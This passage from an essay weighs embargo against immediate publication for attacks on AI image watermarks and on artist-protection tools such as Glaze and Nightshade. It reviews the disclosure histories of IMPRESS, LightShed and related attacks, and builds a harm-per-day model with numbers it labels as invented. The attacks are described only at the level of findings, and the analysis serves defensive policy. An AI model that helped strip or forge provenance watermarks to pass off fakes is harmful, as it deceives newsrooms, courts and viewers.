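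A supporter of embargoes can reply that many deceivers use only tools they can download, and that Cao and colleagues released their tool with step-by-step instructions. This is a fair reason to hold back the tool, but a much weaker reason to keep the result secret.

Cao and colleagues tested only watermark removal, not forgery. A tool that could reliably add SynthID's watermark to a camera photograph would give deceivers an ability they may not already have, so a researcher who found one would have a much better reason to delay publication than one who found a removal method.

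### Whether removal tools reach real deceptions

A new tool for removing watermarks does no harm until somebody uses it to deceive people. Successful removals are hard to count because a fake that has lost its watermark looks the same as a fake from a generator that never adds one.

There is clearer evidence of demand for watermark removal. In October 2025, within weeks of OpenAI launching its Sora video app, websites were offering to remove the app's moving logo from its videos. The logo is visible, so the sites needed no research on invisible watermarks. Removing it is enough to fool most viewers, who never check a video's origin. Anyone with video-editing software can also paste the logo onto genuine footage.

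An embargo would have helped against a deception only if the picture carried an invisible watermark, the deceiver removed it with a method that came from a publication, and somebody checked the picture and believed it because the detector found nothing. A person who shares a fake flood photograph without checking it would have been fooled even with the watermark in place. The harm that secrecy can prevent therefore falls first on newsrooms, fact-checkers, platforms and others who use detectors, though their mistakes can reach large audiences.

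Forgery should leave better records than removal because it prompts complaints like Berg's, although his own evidence suggests a false alarm rather than a forgery. A short list of confirmed forgeries would therefore be mildly reassuring, but we could learn very little from a short list of confirmed removals.

Developers could measure watermark removal better than anyone else. Google's team explored a database of fingerprints as a defence against forgery. The same database could identify pictures circulating online that have lost their watermarks. Ordinary cropping and compression would remove some watermarks, so the company would need to know the usual rate of loss. If the rate jumped in the weeks after a paper appeared, that would be direct evidence that publication increases removal.

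### Who gains more from a published attack

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out the factors that determine whether published research helps attackers or defenders more. They argue that AI researchers had borrowed ideas about disclosure from computer security. Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders, but AI researchers cannot assume the same about their own work.

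Two of the factors apply to both attackers and defenders: whether they would have had the knowledge anyway, and whether they can use it. The other three concern defence. They are how many more people will look for a solution after publication, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to get the solution to everyone who needs it.

The last two columns of the table apply Shevlane and Dafoe's factors to a fault like the one in Titan's editing tool and to an attack that works on most watermarks. Shevlane and Dafoe did not write about watermarks.

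| Factor | Ordinary software bug | Fault in one company's watermark | Removal attack on most watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would people have known anyway? | Often, since several people may find the same bug | Possibly, if customers can notice it | Many attackers would; most picture editors would not |
| Can they use the knowledge? | Attackers often need other bugs too; the vendor's engineers can use it at once | Yes, on both sides | Attackers can once someone packages it; editors need a plain warning |
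| Does publication bring more people to the solution? | Sometimes, but the vendor writes most patches | Hardly, since only the company can change the service | Yes, academic groups |
| Does an effective solution exist? | Usually | Usually | Perhaps only a partial one |
| How hard is it to spread? | Users must install the patch | Easy on the company's own servers | A new watermark protects new pictures; a warning has to reach every newsroom |

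The first row matters most for removal attacks. People who want to remove a watermark have a reason to try every tool they can find, but picture editors don't, and few of them read security papers. When most attackers already know about an attack that most defenders haven't heard of, publishing it gives defenders more new information.

Publication can also bring in people whom a private report would never reach. About a year after Müller and colleagues published their forgeries, outside researchers offered a defence against them. A 45-day embargo would have delayed that defence by at most 45 days, which is short compared with a year. But outsiders do not always find a solution. Pleimling and colleagues tried to build two protections that would survive their own attack, and the attack still removed both. They thought that one watermark, VINE, had a promising design, then found that an almost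 invisible crop destroyed its mark.

The framework is about whether to publish, whereas an embargo only changes the order of events. That order matters because downloading a tool takes minutes and repairing an image generator takes weeks, so publication might help defenders on balance over a year but help attackers more in the first month. An embargo is worth having if the developer uses the delay to repair the generator.

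### What the makers of Glaze did with a warning

Glaze and Nightshade are free tools from the University of Chicago that add faint changes to an artist's pictures. Glaze is meant to stop AI models that train on the pictures from learning the artist's style, and Nightshade is meant to teach them false associations. Removing these changes is similar to removing a watermark, because an attacker must erase a faint signal while keeping the picture usable, but they are not watermarks, since no detector reads them. The tools' developers and the researchers who reported attacks on them have both publicly described what happened.

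*Glaze* (2023) reported that common alterations to a picture protected by the Glaze tool did not defeat the protection. Later that year another group developed an attack called IMPRESS and shared the code with the Glaze team before publishing. *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023) thanked the group for this but disputed its results, because the group had relied on automated scores instead of human judges and the attack did poorly on artists who were not already famous.

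Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) answered both objections with a test in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They chose ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, and trained an image generator on 18 pictures by each. Human raters then compared imitations learned from protected pictures with imitations learned from unprotected ones. If raters preferred the imitations learned from protected pictures half the time, it would mean the protection had done nothing, and if they never preferred them, it would mean the protection had worked perfectly.

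The best single method reached a median of more than 40% against each of Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. It worked about equally well on historical and contemporary artists. Glaze did poorly even when the researchers made no effort to get around it. Raters preferred the imitations from protected pictures 30% of the time, whereas the Glaze team's original results implied at most 10%.

The raters were paid online workers, not artists. Most of the artists the researchers approached did not want to take part in a study that exposed weaknesses in protective tools. Non-artists may miss differences that an artist would notice, but they are also potential customers, and an artist can lose work to an imitation that satisfies customers.

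Hönig and colleagues told the makers of the affected tools about their attack before publishing. The Glaze team thanked them for "responsibly disclosing it to us", confirmed some of their claims and announced version 2.1, with short-term changes to resist the attack. At first, the team tested the attack with its own reconstruction, which damaged the pictures more than the original did. It acknowledged the difference after the researchers shared their code. A developer that has to rebuild an attack may underestimate it, so researchers who keep code from the public should still offer it to the developer.

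The repair only partly protected artists. Hönig and colleagues accepted that version 2.1 resisted the attacks they had described, but pointed out that art already protected with older versions was still vulnerable. An artist can protect a picture again and replace the copy on a website, but cannot replace copies that others have already downloaded. About three months later, another group trained an attack on version 2.1 itself and reported promising results in *GLEAN* (2024).

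The two sides agreed on much of the evidence but disagreed about what it meant. The Glaze team understood Hönig and colleagues to be arguing that imperfect protection is worse than none. The team objected that antivirus programs, firewalls and spam filters are useful despite being imperfect, and that artists are suffering harm now. It added that most artists know they will have to keep updating their tools.

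Hönig and colleagues warned more narrowly that a failed tool may persuade artists to post work they would otherwise have kept offline, which could leave them worse off than if they had been cautious. Both sides can be right about different artists. Partial protection helps an illustrator who has to post pictures to find customers, but not one who would otherwise have kept a portfolio private. Similarly, a watermark detector helps a newsroom that would otherwise check nothing, but harms one that stops calling photographers because the detector seems good enough.

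A year later, *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presented an attack on Nightshade, Glaze and similar tools. The attack detected 99.98% of images protected with Nightshade, with no false positives, and removed the protection. The University of Cambridge, where Foerster works, says the team publicised the attack so that artists would know they were still at risk. According to the LightShed project page, the researchers share their code only for research and only by email request.

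It is less clear whom they warned. Briefly's *Tech to protect images against AI scrapers can be beaten*, a summary of an article in The Register, quotes the team as having worked under "strict responsible disclosure protocols". That summary, the university's announcement and the project page don't identify who received a report or when, so the phrase is nearly useless to a reader who wants to know whether the Glaze team had a chance to respond. The Glaze team's own page on Glaze is more informative about IMPRESS and the attack by Hönig and colleagues, and records that both groups shared their findings with the team.

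### What silence costs

Each day of an embargo, people keep trusting a tool that researchers know is broken. The harm to artists is permanent, because anything they post during that time remains open to copying after the researchers publish. An embargo on a software flaw usually does less harm, since a patch protects a computer from the day its owner installs it.

An editor who doesn't know about a removal attack may take a missing watermark as strong evidence that a picture is real. A careful editor also calls the photographer and looks for other pictures of the same event, which limits the damage. But those checks take time, and editors are most tempted to skip them when news is breaking and the detector has found no watermark.

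If a platform labels pictures automatically whenever it finds a watermark, a removal attack leaves some fakes unlabelled beside many that carry labels. Users may then take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real. A platform can repeat this mistake across millions of pictures, but it can also correct it quickly by changing a rule or rewriting an explanation. That is a reason to include the largest platforms in the private report, despite the greater risk of a leak.

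Courts work more slowly, so a 45-day embargo will overlap with few hearings. When it does, the harm can be serious. A judge might exclude a genuine photograph because it carries a forged watermark, and that decision could stand long after the researchers publish. A researcher who learns that somebody is relying on the detector in a trial should not wait for the planned publication date. They could at least tell the court and both parties that the detector's result is unreliable, without describing the attack.

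Publishing an attack does not immediately end misplaced trust in a protection tool. Hönig and colleagues put downloads of style-protection tools at more than a million when they warned artists in June 2024. A year later, the LightShed team's page listed 8.8 million for Glaze and Nightshade together. The counts cover different sets of tools and don't show who was still using them, but the warning clearly did not stop people from adopting them. Artists may have understood the limits and wanted some protection anyway, as the Glaze team believes, or most may never have heard about the paper. Which explanation is right matters for watermarks, because the case for early publication depends on warnings changing what people do.

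### A model of harm per day

A little arithmetic shows how these considerations combine. Let A be the number of attacked pictures that someone checks with the detector each day, and p the share of them that deceive the person who checks. The harm per day is then A × p deceptions. Publication usually raises A, because more people have the attack, and lowers p, because more people know to distrust the detector. It reduces harm if

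A(after) × p(after) < A(before) × p(before)

All the figures in the table are invented. They describe two attacks on an imaginary company, Tarnbrook. One exploits a forgery fault in its editing tool that Tarnbrook can repair, and the other is a removal attack that it cannot prevent. The removal attack starts from a higher number because similar tools are already in use.

| | Forgery fault with a repair | Removal attack without one |
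|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 2 pictures × 50% = 1 deception a day | 10 pictures × 50% = 5 a day |
| After publication, no repair | 20 pictures × 30% = 6 a day | 12 pictures × 30% = 3.6 a day |
| After a repair | 0.2 a day, mostly from older marks | Does not apply |

Tarnbrook repairs the editing tool 54 days after the report. If the researchers wait until then to publish, the fault causes 54 deceptions before the repair and about 62 in the rest of the year, 116 in all. If they publish on the first day and the repair takes just as long, the fault causes 324 deceptions before the repair and 386 over the year, so the embargo prevents 270.

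On these numbers, immediate publication does better only if the publicity gets Tarnbrook to repair the fault within about a week. Some companies could do that for a simple fault on their own servers, but probably not for one that requires a new watermark.

For the removal attack, publishing on the first day leads to 1,314 deceptions over the year. Waiting 45 days raises the total to 1,377, and waiting the six months that Tarnbrook wanted raises it to 1,566. Each day of delay adds 1.4 deceptions because the attack was already common and the warning prevents more deceptions than the extra attackers cause.

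That result assumes that publication adds only two attacked pictures a day. If publication doubled the number from 10 to 20, deceptions would rise to six a day, and each day of delay would prevent one. With p falling from 50% to 30%, the break-even point is between 16 and 17 pictures a day. A researcher might expect publishing a new kind of attack to push the number above that point, but would expect publishing one that resembles six working attacks to leave it below.

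Taken literally, the model implies that an attack above the break-even point should be kept secret forever, because it assumes that the number of attacks before publication stays at ten. That number would rise as other people discovered the same attack and general-purpose image editors improved, until secrecy no longer held it down.

A short embargo can be worthwhile even when no repair is possible, if the company uses it to prepare a good warning. Suppose a research paper alone lowers p only to 45%, and Tarnbrook's own notice is needed to lower it to 30%. Publishing before the notice is ready would then cause 5.4 deceptions a day, slightly more than staying silent would. If Tarnbrook needs a week to write the notice, the best embargo lasts a week. Nothing in the model justifies waiting another five weeks, so a company that asks for them should explain how it will use the time.

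The model also treats every deception as equally harmful, which is its least realistic assumption. One convincing fake in the last days before an election, or one forged watermark on a photograph of a massacre, could matter more than hundreds of others. If an embargo is due to end in such a week, the researchers could warn newsrooms about the detector beforehand and release the method afterwards.
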